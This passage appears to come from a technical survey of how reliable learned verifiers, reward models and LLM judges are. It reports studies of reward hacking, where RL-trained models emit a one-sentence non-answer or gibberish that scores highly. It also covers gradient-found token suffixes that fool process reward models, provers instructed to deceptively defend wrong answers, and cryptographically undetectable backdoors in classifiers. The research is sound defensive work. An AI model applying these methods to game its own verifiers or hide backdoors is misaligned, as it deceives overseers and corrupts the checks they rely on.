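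The researchers also chose each threshold on the test set, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. To see how the method would work in practice, they set thresholds for Putnam100 using 100 valid solutions to other problems. They could be 90% confident that a verifier would reject at most 5% of future valid solutions only if it rejected at most one of these 100. Voting could meet this condition only by accepting every solution. The propose-and-validate method, with its untrained validator, rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

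Incorrect labels are another source of error. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, whose labels came from PhD-level experts, and found that 5 of its 42 solutions labeled valid were invalid. One of them relied on a theorem that does not exist. With the original labels, a verifier that correctly rejected all five would have broken the 5% limit. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by using a mechanical proof checker as the reference standard, but then every problem must be in simple formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) takes this approach.

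Nie and colleagues also ran their method with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints in mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions held after revision. This result doesn't give a false-acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the method missed.

### Base rates and the cost of review

How far a user can trust an accepted solution also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are valid to begin with. Let p be this share, t the share of invalid candidates that the verifier rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it rejects. If an expert reads everything the verifier accepts, Nie and colleagues show that the number of candidates read per valid one is

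1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose 2% of candidates are valid, and the verifier rejects 90% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. An expert who reads only the accepted candidates then reads 1 + (0.98 × 0.10)/(0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 6.2 for each valid one, compared with 50 without the verifier. The verifier saves most of the work, but more than five in six of the candidates it accepts are invalid. If half the candidates were valid, about nine in ten of those it accepts would be valid, and the expert would read only 1.1 for each valid one.

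The results for research problems are less favourable. When 5% of valid solutions are lost, the trained validator rejects 62.3% of invalid ones and voting rejects 35.9%. At the same base rate, a person would have to read about 20 accepted candidates per valid one with the validator, and about 34 with voting.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

The verifier in *Trust but Verify* can question the prover, whereas the verifiers discussed so far only read finished arguments. The prover, a language model, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier, a second model, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover may defend its answer or change it. Neither model is trained for the task. The method treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

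Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analysed these experiments further in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the verifier. Answers accepted without a change were right 93.5% of the time, and the rest 51.1%, a gap of 42 points. *Trust but Verify* had reported a gap of 32 points for the same two models, so the exact size is not very reliable. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the gap for this pair was −7 points, so the accepted answers were, if anything, less accurate than the others.

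This gap is the difference between how often accepted answers are right and how often other answers are right. A false-acceptance rate is instead the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and Zhang and colleagues also report the counts needed to calculate it. In the table, "accepted" means accepted without a change, and the brackets contain approximate 95% intervals.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accuracy gap | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
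|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | +42 points | 7 of 47 (7–28%) | 101 of 151 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | +35 points | 2 of 45 (1–15%) | 83 of 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | +7 points | 3 of 8 (14–69%) | 109 of 190 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | −7 points | 134 of 417 (28–37%) | 24 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | +28 points | 110 of 298 (32–43%) | 158 of 215 |

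The verifier in the last row accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. The pair still has a large positive gap because its verifier accepted an even larger share of the right ones. In the Gemini pair on GPQA, the prover gave only eight wrong first answers, so the test provides almost no evidence of how often the verifier accepts a wrong one.

*Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku did badly on the harder test because it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only one possible explanation. If this explanation is right, a verifier's acceptances could become less trustworthy as the questions get harder, which is also when users are least able to check the answers.

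In all these runs the prover defended what it believed was the best answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two stress tests on GPQA, again with Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier. In the first, they told Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

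Both rates are lower than the 7 in 47 (14.9%) for Sonnet's honest mistakes, although the intervals overlap. One likely reason is that Sonnet makes honest mistakes mainly on hard questions, where a wrong answer looks right to a capable model. In the stress tests, it had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including the easy ones. A test with a deceptive prover is therefore not necessarily harsher than one with an honest prover.

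The stress tests also cover only two ways of deceiving the verifier. Soundness concerns the best possible prover, so testing any particular prover gives only a lower bound on how often the verifier can be fooled. Error rates are often much higher under attack than on ordinary wrong answers.

### What no efficient test can show

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when a developer uses a model someone else trained, extensive testing can fail to reveal a serious flaw, even if the developer also inspects the network's weights.

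Their theorems concern a classifier, which could be a verifier that accepts or rejects claims. An honest training algorithm produces a classifier h, while a dishonest trainer produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse h′'s verdict on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

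There are two main results, which differ in what the person testing the classifier can see.

- **Access to verdicts only.** If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, a trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to the output of any training algorithm. This is the construction with digital signatures in the example of the bank. Most cryptography depends on this assumption.
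- **Access to all the weights and training data.** For one particular training method, random Fourier features, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who sees the complete classifier. This result assumes that certain problems about general lattices are hard, even for quantum computers.

In the random Fourier features method, the network's first layer has fixed random weights, and training fits only the final layer. Each first-layer unit computes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses all their signs and therefore the verdict. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

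The theorem implies that, unless the cryptographic assumption is false, no efficient test can usually pass honest classifiers and usually fail backdoored ones, because such a test would tell h′ from h. This applies to random samples, searches for bad inputs and, in the second result, any efficient analysis of the weights. It also applies to certificates of robustness. Even if an honest algorithm always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a buyer could not distinguish one of them from a copy that a small change can fool on every input.

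The sampling estimates remain valid despite these theorems, because a backdoored verifier can still reject nearly all ordinary wrong arguments. The theorems require a dishonest trainer and do not show that honest training produces undetectable flaws. The second result applies to networks with a single hidden layer, and nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way. In the first construction, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking part, so someone who can read the weights may notice it, but finding an input that triggers it would still be infeasible without the key.

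The method of tampering also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only by making the labels on some examples depend on a secret condition. If the trained model learns to react to that condition, the attack works, but a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover a good approximation of the condition. If the condition is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install a backdoor that depends on it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

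This is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor and may have none. The argument also requires that the attacker can influence the model only through the labels. It can help a developer who trains a reward model in-house on an outside contractor's labels, but not one who downloads a finished judge, because whoever trained the judge could have chosen the random numbers or edited the weights directly.

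## Drawing many answers and repeating the check

The false-acceptance rates reported so far are for a verifier that reads one answer at a time. In practice, developers often have a model write many answers to the same problem and use the verifier to pick one. If no answer passes, they draw more, and if they distrust a verdict, they run the verifier again. Both practices resemble the repetition that makes Freivalds' check reliable, but they achieve much less with a learned verifier.

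### The precision ceiling

Take a single problem. Each answer that the model writes is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false-acceptance rate on this model's answers to this problem. A draw is therefore both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

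Suppose the developer draws N answers independently and submits one at random from those that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Given that it does, the submitted answer is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the product:

success after N draws = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

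As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s. That limit is the verifier's *precision* on the problem, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and drawing more answers cannot raise the success rate above it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula and extends it to answers from several models.

The table uses t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. It compares success with *coverage*, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct.

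| Draws | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.01 | Coverage, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 89% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 82% | over 99.9% | 15% | 63% |
| no limit | 82% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

The same verifier is quite useful on the easier problem but nearly useless on the harder one, because the solve rate p is the base rate. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, p/(1 − p), by t/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, or 15%. To raise the ceiling on the harder problem to 90%, the developer would need a false-acceptance rate of about 0.1%. To confirm that rate, the developer would have to test the verifier on about 3,000 independent wrong answers and see it reject them all.

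False rejections do less harm. If f is 0, the ceiling is 100% for any t above 0, and rejecting correct answers only increases the number of draws needed. Drawing only a few answers is also fairly safe. Iyengar shows that success falls short of what the same verifier would achieve with f = 0 by at most Nf. With f = 0.05, two draws therefore lose at most 10 points, but at 100 draws the bound is 500 points, which is too large to be informative.

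The formula has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give a coverage of 96%. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Programs that pass weak tests

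*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the argument for a ceiling. Its verifiers were unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The researchers used short programming tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to each task's original ones. The original tests served as the verifier and the full set as the reference standard. One incorrect program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

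For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated how often a program that passes the original tests is correct, which is the accuracy the model could reach with unlimited draws. For many weaker models, this limit was below the share of tasks that GPT-4o solves on its first attempt, so they can't match GPT-4o however many programs they draw.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models have higher "false positive" rates, whereas Iyengar reports that stronger models do. The two papers define the term differently. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar means f, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval+, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. If a weak model solves 10% of its attempts with f = 1.5%, a strong one solves 90% with f = 31%, and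 the tests accept every correct program, then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

So f depends on the model that writes the answers as well as on the verifier, and developers should measure it again when they change the model. If the verifier is a reward model, they can partly correct for the change by resetting its threshold, which they can't do with a fixed set of tests. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9.

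### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

In the formula, the chance of success never falls as N grows. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts is often below ten, even when computing is free. The formula counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, while they also studied cases in which a wrong answer does damage, such as a hidden bug in released software.

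Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. On a single problem, N draws are then worth

(1 − (1 − s)^N) · (a/s − c(1 − a/s)).

The second factor doesn't depend on N. If it is positive, the developer should keep drawing until the verifier accepts an answer, and if it is negative, the developer shouldn't draw at all. An intermediate number of draws can be best only if the problems are a mixture of easier and harder ones that the developer cannot tell apart.

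Stroebl and colleagues model such a mixture, with values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table applies the formula to these values with c = 1.

| Draws | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 |
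| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| no limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 |

The share of correct submissions rises steadily down the table, as the formula implies, but the value peaks at two draws. By then the tests have accepted a program for nearly every easy task. About 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and on those only 37% of accepted programs are correct, so a third draw adds more wrong answers than right ones.

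The measured results were similar. Using 200 programs per task, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of draws was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Results varied more between models when the penalty was low. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of draws, so the best number was much higher. The researchers could not explain why these families differed.

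### Submitting the top-scored answer

Instead of using a threshold, many systems draw N answers and submit the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so the result depends on the precision at the very top rather than the average precision across all reasonably good scores.

In an invented example with p = 0.2, a verifier gives a score of 10 to 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, perhaps because it overrates some confidently written nonsense. It gives a 9 to 50% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and everything else scores lower. If the developer picks at random among answers scoring 9 or more, accuracy can't exceed 81%. If the developer always takes the top score, accuracy rises from 20% with one draw to about 70% with 20 draws. It then falls to 49% with 100 draws and eventually to 33%, because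 with enough draws some answer nearly always scores 10, and two in three answers with that score are wrong.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule from the verifier's *ROC curve*, which plots t against f as the threshold falls from above the highest score. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the odds that the top-scored answer is correct approach m · p/(1 − p) as the number of answers grows. This is the formula for a fixed threshold, with t/f replaced by its limit at the highest scores. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the probability that the top-scored answer is correct approaches 100%. Drawing until an answer passes a very high threshold leads to the same limit.

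The researchers also prove that top-score accuracy can fall with more draws only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold is lowered. In the example, the slope rises from 2 for scores of 10 to 25 for scores of 9.

A short trial therefore can't show how accurate the results would be with many more draws. For any verifier whose accuracy limit is below 100%, and any number of draws n, Dorner and colleagues construct other verifiers whose accuracy is almost the same up to n draws but approaches 0% or 100% as the number of draws grows. Early results depend mostly on how the verifier treats typical answers, while later results depend mostly on a few extreme scores that a short trial may not contain. In their experiments on one school-level arithmetic problem, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three draws and then diverged.

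Whether the top-scored answer is the better choice in practice depends on the verifier and the subject. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that taking the top-scored patch beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points with 16 attempts per issue. On MATH-500, choosing answers by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave a correct answer for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for choosing at random among answers that judges accepted. On the science questions of GPQA, the same method was correct for only about 43% of problems, a lower rate than with a single call to a judge.

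### Taking the most common answer

Without a verifier, a developer can submit whichever final answer the model gives most often. Iyengar reports that this majority vote stays near 43% on MATH for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although the model writes at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the gap. With more draws, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. On the other problems, more draws make a wrong result more likely. For example, if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among three draws might get it right, but a vote among a thousand almost never will.

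In a test on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 256 draws per problem, coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 draws. The correct answer can win the vote with less than half the draws if the wrong answers are scattered. This happened on more than half of the problems that the vote got right.

### Why repeated checks fail to amplify

If drawing more answers can't raise the ceiling, a developer might try to lower f by checking each answer several times and accepting it only if it passes every time. This works for Freivalds' check because each round uses new random bits and has at least a 1/2 chance of rejecting any wrong matrix. Whether it works for a learned verifier depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed across the wrong answers.

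Compare two verifiers that both accept 9% of wrong answers on a single check.

- The first accepts each wrong answer with probability 9%, independently on every check. After five checks, 0.09^5 of the wrong answers have passed them all, or about 0.0006%.
- The second has a blind spot. It accepts 10% of wrong answers with probability 90% on each check and always rejects the rest. After five checks, 0.1 × 0.9^5 of the wrong answers remain, or 5.9%.

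Checking each answer once can't distinguish the two, but after five checks their false-acceptance rates differ by a factor of 10,000. In general, let q be the probability that a particular wrong answer passes one check. The share that passes k checks is the average of q^k over wrong answers, which equals f^k only if q is the same for all of them.

For the second verifier, the extra checks don't raise the precision. Suppose it accepts correct answers with probability 90% on each check. Five unanimous checks then accept 59% of correct answers and 5.9% of wrong ones, the same ten-to-one ratio as a single check. The developer has lost a third of the correct answers that one check would have accepted, without raising the ceiling. A verifier with no randomness is the extreme case, since every further check repeats the first verdict.

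Majority voting among checks is less strict, and it can even make things worse. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k checks accepts. Since the odds at the ceiling are proportional to T_k/F_k, k checks give a lower ceiling than one check exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A vote exaggerates whatever most checks already say about an answer. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass each check with probability 75% and the others with probability 5%, while 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do. With many checks, F rises from 47% to 60% and T stays at 90%. For p = 0.4 the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%.

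The ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase. If every correct answer in the same example passes each check with probability 60%, voting raises T from 60% to 100% and the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar tested whether different judges have different blind spots, using the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and treating each check as a call to one of the eight at random.

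On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time, and if the judges erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of wrong answers would get six or more acceptances. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true ones by 1.026, so the condition for a lower ceiling was met over all answers together. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average and the success rate hardly changed, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money.

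On GPQA, the same judges did benefit from voting. Voting over nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter, raised true acceptances by 7%, and increased success with 64 draws by 4.8 points. Shared errors among judges therefore have to be measured for each subject, as does the false-acceptance rate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

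k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels.

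Kohli's reference standard is the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The result still shows that agreement among models from different companies is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

### Dividing a budget between draws and checks

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many answers to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. Iyengar's method estimates the quantities in the success formula from a small set of labelled problems and picks the division of the budget with the highest predicted success. On new problems, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.7 points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Never repeating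 a check worked well on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, and always using nine checks was never the best choice.

How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of draws. On SWE-Bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of them. Requiring the patch to pass a language-model verifier reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. With more attempts, a stricter threshold became worthwhile.

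Adding a second model helps less than its accuracy alone would suggest, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points predicted by a calculation that assumed independent failures.

When many problems share one budget, the developer must also choose which ones get more attempts. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found at least 13 published methods that give the most attempts to the hardest problems. For a problem with solve rate p, the chance that the first success comes on attempt k + 1 is p(1 − p)^k. This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), so on a limited budget, extra attempts help most on problems of middling difficulty, and the developer should give up on the hopeless ones. With a reliable verifier and difficulty estimated from a related model's past results, this approach raised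 the share of problems solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%.

The gain survived when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. At solve rates of a few percent, a verifier with that 5% error rate accepts as many wrong answers as correct ones, or more. Accepting a wrong answer also ends the search before the problem is solved. Most of the learned reward models that Bae tested on hard problems could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

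## Provers that search for the verifier's errors

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours ones the verifier overrates, even though they weren't written to mislead. A prover can also search for the verifier's errors, either because someone wants a false claim accepted or because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. The number of errors it finds depends largely on what it can learn about the verifier before submitting an argument.

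### What the prover can use

| Access | What the prover can do | What a test with such provers measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | write or alter arguments without trying them out on the verifier | average-case soundness, for the distribution those arguments come from |
| Score queries | submit many arguments, read the scores and adapt | limited-prover soundness, for provers with that search method and that many queries |
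| Gradients | use the verifier's weights to compute how a change in the text would move the score | limited-prover soundness for a stronger class of provers, the nearest practical approach to the worst case |

The deceptive provers that Zhang and colleagues tested on GPQA had no access in this sense, because Sonnet could reply to Haiku's challenges but couldn't test its defence on Haiku first. A model that trains on a verifier's scores has query access, even if nobody intends an attack. Gradient access fits the classical definition, which has always let the prover read the verifier's program, and anyone can get it for an open model by downloading the weights.

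In principle, each level of access includes the one before, since a prover with the weights can compute the scores itself. A verifier that is sound against every prover with gradients is therefore also sound against provers with less access. Experiments don't always follow this order, because a particular gradient-based search can miss errors that a cruder search finds.

### Three attacks on process reward models

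*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three process reward models at all three levels of access. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, so the score of the last step is used as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step, and its lowest step score is used for the whole solution. All scores run from 0 to 1.

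In the test without access, the researchers had GPT-4o edit existing solutions to mathematics problems in eight ways and compared the verifiers' scores before and after. Four edits change only the style, by rephrasing, lengthening, shortening or reordering within a step. The other four are meant to break the solution's logic or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger verifiers.

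| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The four edits to style | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Unrelated question put in place of the original | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style changes barely affect either verifier's score, while corrupted logic lowers it a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. When the solution contains an unfounded assumption, many of Qwen's scores drop by almost 1 and many others don't change, a split that the averages don't show. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably detects an unrelated question and that Qwen largely doesn't, but the averages they report suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which model does better on that edit.

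They conclude that such verifiers detect fluent writing and do not really check reasoning. This seems too strong for Qwen, because a pure fluency detector would not lower its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question change. Some of the edits are also debatable tests. Deleting the question doesn't make a solution wrong, and in the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the later steps may not depend on that assumption.

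For the test with gradients, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. They searched for a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the average score of the eight solutions when added to each. They then added the same sequence to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 examination, which they had not used in the search. These are the average scores before and after adding 100 tokens.

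| Verifier | Solutions used in the search | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

Against the smallest verifier, the 100-token sequence raised the average score of eight held-out solutions to 0.924. Scores cannot exceed 1, so at least seven of the eight scored above 0.5. The sequence cannot have repaired their reasoning, because it was the same for every problem and was found without using these ones. Shorter sequences raised the average less, to 0.529 with 50 tokens and 0.335 with one. The attacker doesn't need the exact 100-token sequence, because the region of high scores around it was about twice as large as the one around a random sequence.

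In the last test, the prover could only query scores. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, with the verifier's score as the only reward. When the verifier was Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

To find out what the verifier was rewarding, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain is unlikely to reflect much better reasoning, because the model solved so few problems.

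This is surprising, because rephrasing changed almost nothing in the first test. Training may have moved the model towards unusual solutions whose scores depend on wording, which are rare in a test on ordinary solutions. But the first test used the larger Skywork model, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report rephrasing the untrained model's solutions, so part of the drop may come from the rephrasing itself.

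With Qwen as the verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The verifier scored that sentence correctly, since it contains no mathematical error, but falsely accepted the response as a solution. Scoring a response by its lowest step score works only if the response contains the steps that a solution needs.

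Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that models trained with rewards from another process reward model ended up producing pleasantries or empty responses. They point out that such a verifier processes text left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. A developer can block this exploit by rejecting any response without a final answer, but no equally simple rule would remove the stylistic exploit.

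### How much the study shows

Eight solutions are enough to show that a prover can find errors in a verifier, but too few to estimate how common those errors are. If seven of the eight held-out solutions passed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate would run from about 47% to nearly 100%. The study also covers only three open models, none of them large.

The training experiment was an especially hard test for the verifiers, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems and so produces few correct solutions to reward. Cheng and colleagues trained somewhat stronger models on easier problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The best saved version of one model with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training. This was slightly above the 48.3% the model reached when rewarded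 for correct final answers. However, the model trained on the process reward model's scores began to exploit the verifier at step 270.

Larger provers aren't necessarily safer. *PAPO* (2026) reports that another model with 7 billion parameters, trained on process scores alone, had fallen to 2.4% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems after 1,000 steps. When it got stuck on a hard problem, it switched to memorised material that scored well and confidently answered a different question.

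The way a verifier is trained also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compares two verifiers with the same design and training solutions. One learned from human labels on the solution steps, and the other learned from a language model's probabilities, without labels. A model trained against the labelled verifier collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps. The same model completed its training against the unlabelled verifier with no sign of exploiting it, as did a smaller model. A third model learned to exploit both verifiers. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference between the verifiers. The unlabelled verifier may also do worse than the best supervised ones on standard tests of finding errors.

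### Whether the resistant verifier is sound

Tiwari and colleagues describe Qwen as fully resistant to the gradient attack. They suggest that the lowest-score rule protects it, because text that raises one step's score pushes another step's score below the threshold.

A failed search would explain the numbers at least as well. The attack was supposed to raise the average score of eight solutions, but it lowered it from 0.658 to 0.437. In the first test, padding solutions with extra words changed Qwen's scores by only −0.01 on average, so many harmless additions would probably have left the average near 0.65, and the search didn't find any of them. A search can easily fail this way because gradients apply to continuous quantities, while text consists of separate tokens. The search has to work with mixtures of tokens and gradually force each mixture into a single token, but a mixture that scores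 well may have no good token nearby.

The results for Skywork-7B raise the same doubt. Adding one token lowered the average on the solutions used in the search from 0.287 to 0.222, and 50 tokens did slightly better than 100, although a longer sequence gives the search more freedom. Tiwari and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that size provides some defence, and it may, but the search results are too erratic to establish this.

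In the training experiment, a prover with less access, but free to write the whole response, found a response that Qwen wrongly scored at 1.0, so Qwen is unsound as a judge of whole responses. It is still unknown whether adding text to an existing flawed solution could make Qwen accept it.

### Meaningless text with high scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the GPQA tests) searched for text that no reader would take for an answer. This rules out a common defence of reward models, that the attack text often isn't clearly wrong. Their target was an outcome reward model for general chat, built on Llama. They trained an attacking model on only the target's scores, and a fixed scrambling turned each of its responses into gibberish before the target scored it.

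None of 800 random gibberish sequences outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and their average score was −3.4. A tester using the usual rule for zero acceptances could have concluded that less than about 0.4% of such sequences beat a good answer. With one type of scrambling, the attacking model's gibberish beat GPT-5's answer about 1% of the time before training and in all 800 cases afterwards. With another type, the rate after training was 97.6%. On a second reward model, built on Qwen, the rates after training for the two types were 92.9% and 97.9%.

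So the search found errors that a random sample of the same size would probably not have contained. The researchers also truncated some of the successful responses. At every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers, but at the full 2,048 tokens it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A tester who read only the first three-quarters of each response would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

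These errors are most dangerous when an outsider can submit text to a reward model and nobody reviews its scores. They matter less when a person reads the text or a simple language filter checks it, because either will catch gibberish immediately. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce such strings by accident, since it starts from a model that writes fluent text.

### Exploits by category

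Many realistic exploits are readable answers with one well-hidden flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good and a flawed answer to the same question. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added a specific flaw to each while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the pairs. The flaws fall into 13 subcategories, including invented authority, missing steps in the reasoning, and confident answers with necessary caveats removed.

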